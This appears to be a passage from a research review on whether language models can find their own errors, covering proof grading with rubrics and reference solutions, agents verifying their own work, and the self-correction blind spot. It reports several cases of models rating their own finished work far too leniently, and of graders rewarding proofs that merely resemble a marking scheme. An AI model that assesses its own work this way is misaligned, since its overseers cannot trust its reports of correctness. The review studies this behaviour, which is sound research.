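| Feng and colleagues, the 26 answers | Five older question-answering systems | No |

Nobody seems to have published an experiment designed to compare how well models find their own errors with and without a reference answer. The closest figures are in an appendix to *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Without the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 8 points lower on its own faulty solutions than on the other models', but with the certified answer it was 9 points higher. The answer therefore raised Gemini's detection rate about 17 points more on its own faulty solutions than on the others', as one might expect if the belief behind a mistake also prevents a model from noticing it.

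That is only a hint, because neither difference was statistically significant. With 32 to 55 solutions in each comparison, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The pattern was also reversed when Fable 5 checked solutions by Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model. Fable 5 did 7 points better on those solutions than on the rest without the answer, and 12 points worse with it.

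Two other experiments had models check their own work, but neither varied whether the models saw the reference answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, eight models looked for the first false step in their own reasoning, either after an oracle label marked the solution as wrong or after they judged it wrong themselves. They never saw the reference answer. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions, which shows the effect of changing the solution's author.

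A model without a reference can try to make one by solving the problem again. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a method in which a judge first answers the question, then grades an agent's answer against its own. This helped judges recognise wrong answers when their own answer was right. When their own answer was wrong, they became less accurate and could penalise correct answers.

The method is riskier for self-critique, because a model that solves the same problem twice may repeat its mistake, and the second answer would then appear to confirm the first. In the physics experiment, checkers missed far more errors when given a matching wrong answer than when given no answer. Their prompt presented the wrong answer as correct, which would not happen with a model's own second attempt, so the effect on self-critique may well be smaller.

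## Does a rubric raise the score as a reference answer does?

How much a rubric helps depends on what it contains. General criteria, such as most of those in the physics students' rubric, apply to any solution, whereas a marking scheme is written for one problem and may contain the key steps of its solution.

### What a marking scheme gives away

Suppose a model has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. It factorises the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), points out that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, and concludes that the product is a multiple of 6. The conclusion is true, but the proof has a gap, because not every multiple of 3 is a multiple of 6 (9 isn't, for example). The model should have added that at least one of the three numbers is even.

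A checker could receive any of these:

| Help | What it contains |
|---|---|
| General criteria | "Every claim must follow from what comes before. Take off marks for gaps and for arguments that rest only on examples." |
| Marking scheme | "One point for factorising, one for showing that a factor is a multiple of 3, one for showing that a factor is even." |
| Reference solution | "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). One factor is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so the product is a multiple of 6." |

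With the general criteria, the checker still has to notice that the last step doesn't follow, but with the marking scheme it only has to see that the proof never mentions even numbers, which it can do without understanding why they matter. It can find the same omission by comparing the proof with the reference solution.

A marking scheme can reveal more than a solution, because it may list likely mistakes and how many points each one loses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The scheme divides seven points among the four main steps of the reference solution and names two theorems that can complete the proof. A proof that stops after the second step can earn at most three points.

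Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the reference solution when it wrote that scheme. Writing a good scheme without a solution is much harder, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open problem.

### Marking proofs with different kinds of help

Ma and colleagues tested every combination of the two kinds of help. They collected 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, guided by a marking scheme for each problem. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

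Six models then marked the same proofs. The table gives the average distance between their marks and the experts', and how far the models were too generous overall:

| Help | Average error, six models | Too generous by | Average error, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.21 points | 1.70 points | 1.68 points |
| Reference solution only | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Marking scheme only | 1.26 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
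| Both | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The marking scheme reduced the average error by 0.94 points, nearly three times as much as the reference solution did. Only o3 did better with both the scheme and the reference solution than with the scheme alone, and most of the differences between those two conditions were small.

The models in the "neither" row still had basic marking instructions, so the experiment measures what problem-specific help adds to those instructions. It can't show how much general criteria help by themselves.

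### Finding errors or learning how to award points?

The experts and the models used the same marking schemes, which set out how to divide the points as well as what a good proof should contain. When Ma and colleagues replaced each problem's scheme with a different one, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. Some of the original gain must therefore have come from using the same scheme as the experts.

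Their ranking results help separate the two effects. They measured how well each model ranked the three proofs of the same problem, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts and 0 means no relationship. A model that scores every proof one point too high can still rank them perfectly. The average over the six models was 0.32 with neither kind of help, 0.41 with the reference solution and 0.47 with the marking scheme. The reference solution achieved almost two thirds of the marking scheme's improvement in ranking, but only about a third of its reduction in error. Much of the scheme's extra advantage seems to come from changing how strictly the models marked, rather than from helping them tell better proofs from worse ones.

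o3's strictness varied with the quality of the proof, though. Without help, it overmarked weak proofs (those the experts marked 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. For strong proofs (5 to 7), its marks were 0.8 points higher with help than without. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model with neither a solution nor a marking scheme struggles to judge how much progress a proof makes.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, provide a check on the effect of sharing a scheme, because their models derived their own rubrics from reference solutions. They used two collections of proofs:

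- MathArena, a website that tests models on recent competitions, supplied 385 proofs by a dozen models, which human judges had marked from 0 to 7. Mahdavi and colleagues kept only about one in seven of the proofs marked zero, since there were so many.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 90 proofs for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human evaluators graded these on a general four-level scale from "incorrect" to "correct", which the researchers converted to marks of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

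Without problem-specific help, the model had only a general scale, on which 0 meant no progress, 5 one small flaw and 7 perfect. The next version added a similar reference solution. The full version also broke that solution into steps, wrote a rubric from them and marked the proof against it, but no version tested the rubric without the solution.

| Help | MathArena: average error | MathArena: correlation with human marks | IMO shortlist: average error | IMO shortlist: correlation with human marks |
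|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scale only | 2.32 points | 0.66 | 1.76 points | 0.60 |
| Reference solution added | 2.27 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.70 |
| Reference solution and derived rubric | 1.49 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.73 |

Adding a rubric reduced the error by 0.32 points, even though the human evaluators of the shortlist proofs had no problem-specific marking scheme to share. More elaborate rubrics reduced the error slightly further. Marking a proof several times and averaging the results did not consistently help, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement.

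However, the rubric hardly changed the correlation with human marks. Most of the rise in correlation came from the reference solution. A constant difference in strictness doesn't affect correlation, just as it doesn't affect ranking. The model with only the general scale almost never gave a mark below 3. Its average error was larger than if it had given every proof the average human mark, which would have produced errors of 1.87 points on MathArena and 1.68 on the shortlist. But its marks still contained useful information, since they rose and fell with the human ones.

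Mahdavi and colleagues found that this model could already separate complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but could not tell a proof that had made some progress from one that had made none. A rubric is an obvious remedy for that, but deciding how much credit an incomplete proof deserves is a different task from detecting that something is wrong with it.

### Planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors by hand, each chosen to lose specific points on the marking scheme. Two annotators marked the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Models marked each proof either with both the reference solution and the marking scheme or with neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

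Ospanov and colleagues mainly measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements most. The two annotators scored 0.76 with each other. They tested 13 versions of models in both conditions, taking the most common of 16 marks for each proof:

| Result | With both kinds of help | With neither |
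|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, 13 model versions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Highest agreement | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Average error, 13 model versions | 1.96 points | 1.95 points |

The models' average agreement with the annotators rose with help, but their average error did not fall. Nine of the model versions agreed better with help and four agreed worse. Agreement for Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, fell from 0.46 without help to 0.30 with it.

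Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a marking scheme can lead smaller models to award most of the points on each line, because the proof superficially resembles what the line requires. The marks fit this explanation, since 12 of the 13 versions were too generous on average with a marking scheme, whereas ten were too harsh without one.

Help had the opposite effect in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where it made the models less generous. GPT-5 was tested in both experiments. Help moved its scores from 1.0 point too high to 0.3 points too high in the earlier experiment, but from 0.6 points too low to 1.0 point too high in the later one.

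The choice of proofs may explain some of this. Ma and colleagues used models' own attempts, many of them poor, and a marking scheme shows how much such an attempt lacks. Ospanov and colleagues used edited copies of correct solutions, which match a reference solution nearly everywhere, so a model that looks for similarities may miss the planted fault. Even o3, with five rounds of marking and both kinds of help, made a similar mistake in the earlier study, sometimes rewarding proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme although their central claims were false.

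### When the verdict is only right or wrong

A reference solution barely helped models judge proofs in one experiment without partial credit. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their national selections, labeled more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two experts judging the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Eight models then judged 292 of the proofs, with and without a reference solution.

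| Judge | Accuracy without the solution | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 75.4% |
| Average of all eight | 82.3% | 83.4% |

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that access to the solution does little to improve error detection. A certified answer helped much more in the physics experiment, but the gain came from solutions whose final answer was visibly wrong. Many proof problems state the conclusion in the question, so a faulty proof ends with the same conclusion as a sound one.

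The result has a weakness as evidence about unaided judgment because the problems come from public competitions, and a model may have learned the official solutions in training. Supplying a solution the model already knows would add little. Dekoninck and colleagues also did not test a marking scheme or report the solution's effects on false alarms and missed errors separately.

They contrast their findings with those of *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the six 2025 USAMO problems in which models performed poorly as judges. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's older models, its small set of problems, and its harder task of giving marks on a scale. Mahdavi and colleagues cite the same study, along with earlier work of their own, as evidence that models did not reliably recognise invalid solutions or apply rubrics consistently. A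 model given a rubric may therefore still use it badly.

In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) give another example of help that made little difference. They trained small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to mark schoolchildren's short answers using a rubric and a sample solution written by GPT-4o-mini. Removing the sample solution lowered the average score by only 0.1 points out of 100 on macro-F1, which measures how accurately a model assigns each possible mark and counts rare marks as much as common ones. Across the four comparisons, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.7.

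Those one-sentence sample solutions may not have been much help. For a question that asked for four steps in protein synthesis, the printed example describes only the first. The models had also trained on thousands of marked answers to the same questions, which could have taught them what a good answer looks like, and they always had the rubric. The experiment shows that a weak sample solution can be redundant, but it doesn't show that these models could mark without any help.

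### When models mark their own proofs

Most of these experiments had models mark other models' proofs, or proofs that people had altered. When researchers reported a model's marks on its own proofs separately, those marks were usually less accurate. In Ma and colleagues' study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made their largest errors on their own proofs, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many and DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 too many, and it marked o3's slightly too harshly. But o3 marked its own proofs too harshly, so the larger errors do not always come from leniency. In a similar comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the models had no solution, and three of the four judged their own proofs least accurately.

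Neither comparison varied the help given, so they can't show whether a marking scheme makes a model better at judging its own work. A scheme might help by naming a step that the model wrongly treated as unnecessary. But it might help less than it does with other models' proofs, if the model judges that its own argument satisfies every item in the scheme.

In the *RefGrader* study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all of the shortlist proofs and also marked them without problem-specific help. The fall in error from 1.76 to 1.26 points therefore seems to be largely an effect on a model marking its own work. The error fell more on the MathArena proofs, most of which other models wrote, but those proofs were for different problems and had a different spread of marks.

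The other is a selection test by Ma and colleagues, who had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, mark them all and choose the best. When o3 had a reference solution, a marking scheme and five rounds of marking, human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs. With a single round of marking, it chose best with both kinds of help, less well with only the reference solution and worst with neither. Problem-specific help therefore made o3 better at comparing its own proofs. However, choosing the best of 16 does not require finding the error in any of them, and o3 received each proof as work to mark. A model may be more lenient when it reviews an answer in the conversation where it wrote it, as the software experiments on self-attribution found. None of these studies tested whether a marking scheme would correct that.

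## How often do models find their own errors with no help?

In studies published in 2026, models found between about 10% and just over 80% of their own errors without help, depending on the model, the task and what counts as finding an error.

### Agents that check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. It tested ten agents, which are language models that carry out computer tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Each agent made three attempts at each of 89 tasks, such as completing an unfinished mathematical proof so that it compiles. The agents' basic instructions did not tell them to test their work.

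Three language models read the record of each attempt, identified when the agent first had a complete solution, and classified what the agent found in its first round of checks. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests on it, without showing the agent the results.

The agents almost always checked their work (99.5% of the time), but the checks missed many errors:

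| Agent's model | First solution right | Wrong solutions its checks exposed | Right solutions its checks passed | Exposed errors it repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 93.1% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 87.4% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
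| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The strongest agents exposed a smaller share of their errors than the weakest, but they weren't necessarily worse at checking, since they made fewer errors and those were probably harder to catch. Even so, when a strong agent's checks find no error, that is only modest evidence that its solution is right. GPT-5.5's first solutions were right 49% of the time, and those that passed its checks were right 64% of the time.

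The detection rates may overstate what the agents noticed, because an error counted as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it. They may also miss errors the agents noticed later, since they cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points between its first and final solutions, but repairs of errors exposed in the first round account for only about 19 of those points (0.508 × 0.496 × 0.755 ≈ 0.19). Nearly all the rest must have come from the agent later fixing wrong solutions that had passed the first checks.

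The agents had no answer key, but they had some help. In one attempt, GLM-5.2 wrote a faulty proof, ran the compiler, and repaired the step on line 13 where the compiler reported an error. This isn't intrinsic self-correction because the compiler found the error, though a user can also supply a compiler for a new task. The scores don't measure how many errors the same models would find just by rereading their work.

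### Checks before and after the answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and they do much of their checking there. *ReasoningFlow* (June 2026) reports an average of 19.1 checks of individual steps per chain, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Checks of a finished solution achieved much less, and most ended by restating the original answer, whether or not it was right.

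A reasoning model has therefore already done much of its self-correction before it gives its first answer. The errors left in that answer are the ones it failed to correct, so it may find few of them afterwards and still be good at self-correction overall. This also makes old and new models hard to compare, because GPT-3.5's wrong answers include slips that a reasoning model might have fixed before answering.

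A model can be very lenient when it judges its own finished work. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (November 2026) describes a system that collects several solutions to a problem and uses a checker to decide which are sound. The researchers varied the checker while keeping the solutions, prompt and decision rule the same. The model that had written the solutions judged them sound roughly ten times as often as an independent checker did, and its checking did more harm than good.

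The September 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* compares published results in arithmetic, everyday reasoning, planning and programming. Intrinsic self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, whereas outside feedback raised scores in every comparison. That consistency is less impressive because the survey counts oracle labels, which can't lower a score, as outside feedback.

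### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these explanations. Tsui inserts an error into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue. In a matching test, the same words appear in the user's message. In one example, the question is the sum of 1 and 1, and the supplied answer is 3. The model ended its reply without correcting the answer when it appeared to be the model's own, but corrected it to 2 when it was in the user's message.

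The test has three sets of questions: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with errors planted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine errors from language models. The score is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. Tsui then defines the blind spot as:

1 − (score when the error appears as the model's own ÷ score when it appears as the user's)

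Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, reached the right answer to 99.7% of the trivial questions when the user had made the error, and 42.7% when the error was presented as its own. Its blind spot on those questions, meaning the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57%. Its average blind spot across all three sets was 41%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

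The 64.5% is a relative loss, not the share of their errors that the models missed. On the harder mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 38.2% on errors attributed to the user and 8.0% on its own. That relative loss is a blind spot of 79%, but the model also failed on most of the errors attributed to the user.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% to 79.3% correct, compared with the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. "Wait" contains no information about the question or the error, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors, even though they didn't do so without the added word.

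Tsui attributes this to training. Ordinary training conversations contain few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while text from reasoning models contains many. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that depends on whether text appears as the user's or the model's. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user text made the models correct more of the errors that appeared to be their own. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so it seems to work in some other way.

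"Wait" is similar to the general prompt "check your work", which a user can always add. But every reply in these tests contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model would change a correct answer after the same word. GPT-3.5 changed many correct answers when Huang and colleagues told it to look for problems.

The planted errors are also ones that a model might never make. Tsui collected errors that three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had made and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they knew enough to catch. For these models at least, most real mistakes went uncorrected even when they appeared to come from the user.

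### Does a fresh session help?

An easy way to make a model's work look like somebody else's is to paste it into a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model generated 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each then received five planted errors. Song compared four kinds of review:

| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
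|---|---|---|---|
| First review in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only when both are high. The fresh session given only the work clearly scored higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a first review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

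The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over both. Song narrowed the claim after finding that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs, and that the records of one same-session run might not be the model's unedited output. The model also wrote its fresh-session reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, and a program compared all of them with Korean descriptions of the errors. This mismatch could have favoured either kind of session.

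Opus 4.6 missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition. Some of these misses may be scoring errors, since the program counted an error as found only if the review described it in similar enough words and placed it near the right line. Some of the reported problems that matched no planted error may also have been real. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether a fresh session helps when a mistake comes from a false belief, which the model would still have in the new session.

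Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit when models rated software fixes in a new conversation. Their models only had to rate working fixes above broken ones, which is easier than finding and describing five errors in a document.

### Judging one's own reasoning about sound

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) compared models' judgments of their own work with their judgments of other models' work. Six models answered questions about sound recordings, producing 3,872 chains of reasoning. Language models and human reviewers labelled each step as right or wrong. The same six models then judged the steps without seeing the labels.

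Four of the six models judged their own reasoning less accurately than the other models' reasoning. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best judges, had the largest drops. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B judged their own reasoning more accurately.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's answering and checking may share weaknesses. But a strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot, which would produce the same drop. Comparing how well each model and other judges assess the same reasoning would help separate these explanations, but the reported gaps don't make that comparison. Tsui's experiment avoids the problem by using the same error in both conditions.

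### Repairing an error without detecting it

In Li's January 2026 experiment, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1% of its wrong solutions but recognised only 10.1% as wrong when asked whether they were correct. So it had failed to recognise the error in at least 28 of the 43 solutions it corrected.

This can happen because the two prompts call for different work. A model that has added 17 and 25 and written 32 may read through the line and accept it when asked whether the solution is correct. If it is instead asked to check each step and provide a corrected solution, it may fix the error by redoing the sum and writing 42, without comparing the two results or noticing that the first was wrong.

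Solving a problem again can spoil right answers in the same way. Suppose a new attempt is right with probability *p*, whatever the first answer was, and the model always adopts the new answer. It then repairs a share *p* of its wrong answers and keeps a share *p* of its right ones. If its initial accuracy was *a*, its accuracy after revision is:

ap + (1 − a)p = p

The model has only answered the same questions again. It can appear to correct many errors even if its second answers are no more accurate on average than its first.

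A repair rate is therefore weak evidence about self-critique unless the researcher also reports how many right answers the model changes to wrong ones. Li never gave Claude 3 Haiku back its 352 right answers, and getting 12% of them wrong the second time would have cancelled out its 43 repairs. The same caution applies to the 60.8% repair rate it reached after up to three rounds of reflection.

Li also asked each model to name the step where it had gone wrong, then gave it that step as a hint. With the hint, the repair rate fell from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5. A mistaken hint can direct a model to a correct step and leave the real error in place. Tyen and colleagues got the opposite result because they supplied the true location. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but in the results table DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight of its 30 errors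 with hints and five without. Those numbers are too small to establish whether hints helped or hurt DeepSeek-Chat.

DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate of the three models, at 94%, but had the lowest unaided repair rate, at 16.7%. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the question, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. The results from Luo and colleagues' agents fit the broader idea that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find. Li's own evidence for this idea is weak, because a repair rate based on 30 errors is very imprecise and the models classified their own errors. All three models are also old, so we can't infer current models' rates from theirs.

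### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published results in June that are more favourable to self-correction. Five models answered questions, reviewed their answers and revised them with no outside information. The effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
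| Satisfiability | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The Gemini column combines two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro for the rest.

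A satisfiability problem lists conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The model has to choose a value for every variable so that all the conditions hold. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Kamoi and colleagues had made an exception for this kind of task. Each of the five models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the problems.

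The same pattern appeared within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate 23 of its tasks for how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. Revision helped more on tasks with higher ratings (the correlation was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning). On average, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on one type of logic puzzle and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendation.

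The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are much weaker evidence of error-finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11% of its answers right, then changed more than three quarters of those to wrong ones (8.5 percentage points) and corrected only about 12% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose. Random guesses between five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% can improve just by changing its answers. In Codenames, a word-association game, the same model changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell.

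The satisfiability result has a weakness too. The first prompt asked for values that satisfy every condition, while the review prompt also told the model to check the conditions one by one. The researchers made sure the review prompt revealed nothing new about the problem, but adding the checking instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the gain. They also didn't test whether several independent attempts would have worked as well. Still, models that were merely trying again would have lost more right answers, so the tested models could probably tell when a combination of values worked.

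### Can better prompts make self-correction work?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier failures came from bad experimental settings. They object that Huang and colleagues asked the model to "find problems" with its answer, which hinted that there were some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. It changed its answer to a tropical forest after the "find problems" prompt, but kept the field when asked neutrally to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one.

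They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. GPT-3.5 did worse at self-correction on everyday-knowledge questions at higher temperatures, but GPT-4's performance hardly changed.

With the temperature at zero, average accuracy across the tests was:

| Model | First answer | After the "find problems" prompt | After the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
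| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The objection to the prompt is a good one. Three of the four models lost 6 to 12 points with the "find problems" prompt and lost nothing with the neutral one, so poor prompting probably caused much of the loss in the earlier experiments.

The evidence that the models can find their errors is much weaker. The neutral prompt raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the gain was 0.08 points, or about one question in 1,200. On school arithmetic it was 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues gained nearly 6 points there with a similar model by taking the most common of three answers, which also uses three calls to the model. Liu and colleagues compared their prompts on the same questions they reported results on, so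 these small gains may partly reflect the choice of prompt.

Their largest improvement started from a suspiciously low score. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 73.7% to 85.4% on average across three tests. But its first answers on school arithmetic scored only 74.5%, compared with 85.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The "find problems" prompt also raised the larger model's arithmetic score, to 86.2%. Something other than reasoning, such as the format of its first answers, may have lowered its initial score.

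## Does the aided score predict the unaided one?

Researchers often publish only an aided score. A reader could still estimate the unaided score from it if scaffolding raised every model's score by the same amount, but not if scaffolding helps some models much more than others.

Suppose three models check the same 100 faulty solutions with a reference answer and then, in new conversations, without one:

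| Model | Errors found with help | Errors found without help | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 30 | 62 |
| B | 88 | 55 | 33 |
| C | 85 | 48 | 37 |

Scores fall by an average of 44 points without the scaffold. Subtracting 44 from each aided score predicts unaided scores of 48, 44 and 41, which are 18 points too high for Model A, 11 too low for Model B and 7 too low for Model C. Someone who chose the model with the highest aided score would pick Model A, which has the lowest unaided score.

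A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here Model A goes from first to third, B from second to first, and C from third to second. The ranks change by 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these changes add up to 6. For *n* models, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times the sum of the squares, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). In this case it is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

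A result like this from only three real models would mean very little, because half of the six possible rankings give a correlation of −0.5 or lower.

### Rankings in the published experiments

Four teams tested at least six models with and without help and published a score for each model. Their scores give these rank correlations:

| Experiment | Help | Models | What the score measures | Rank correlation |
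|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Reference answer | 12 | Accuracy of verdicts | 0.91 |
| Srivatsa and colleagues, school problems | Reference solution | 6 | Naming the first wrong step | 0.94 |
| Srivatsa and colleagues, harder problems | Reference solution | 6 | Naming the first wrong step | 0.94 |
| Ma and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | 6 | Average marking error | 0.83 |
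| Ma and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | 6 | Ranking proofs of the same problem | 0.37 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | 14 | Average marking error | 0.52 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | 14 | Agreement with human marks (kappa) | 0.57 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | Reference solution and marking scheme | 14 | Correlation with human marks | 0.78 |

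All the correlations are positive, so models that do well with help tend to do well without it. The first three are very high. With six models, two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.94 or higher only once in 120 tries, on average.

However, a high rank correlation doesn't mean that every model's score falls by the same amount. On the harder problems in Srivatsa and colleagues' test, removing the reference solution lowered GPT-4o's score from 43.7% to 39.3% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 39.5% to 24.1%. The aided scores correctly ranked GPT-4o higher, but they showed a lead of only 4 points, compared with 15 unaided.

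General ability could also explain much of the agreement. The twelve models in Yan and colleagues' test range from 1 billion to 235 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Ranking the models by size alone gives a correlation of 0.74 with their unaided scores. The aided score has a higher correlation, 0.91, but much of that reflects how badly the very small models judge.

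The proof-marking results are harder to interpret. In Ospanov and colleagues' results for single attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the third-best kappa of the 14 model versions with help and the tenth-best without it, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from tenth with help to fourth without it. But the unaided kappas from third place to tenth were all between 0.34 and 0.46, and all the unaided scores came from 48 proofs of six problems, so a different set of proofs could easily have changed the order. The correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.85.

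How well aided scores predict unaided ones also depends on the measure, and the better measure differed between the two marking experiments. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the prediction was better when the score was the average error, which depends on how strictly a model marks. In Ospanov and colleagues' experiment, it was better when the score was a correlation with human marks, which ignores strictness. Reporting only one measure would be a mistake.

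### Scores near the maximum hide differences

Help can push every model's score so close to the maximum that the scores barely distinguish the models, which is called a ceiling effect. In the invented example, the aided scores span 7 points and the unaided scores span 25. If Models A and B were equally good with help, chance would still produce a gap of four or more errors in 100 about a third of the time. Chance would produce the 25-point unaided gap between equally good models less than one time in a thousand.

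In Yan and colleagues' results, two models with nearly equal aided scores differed more without aid. With the reference answer, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% and Qwen3-235B scored 93.8%, a difference of four verdicts in 2,000. Without it, Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% and Qwen3-235B scored 80.2%.

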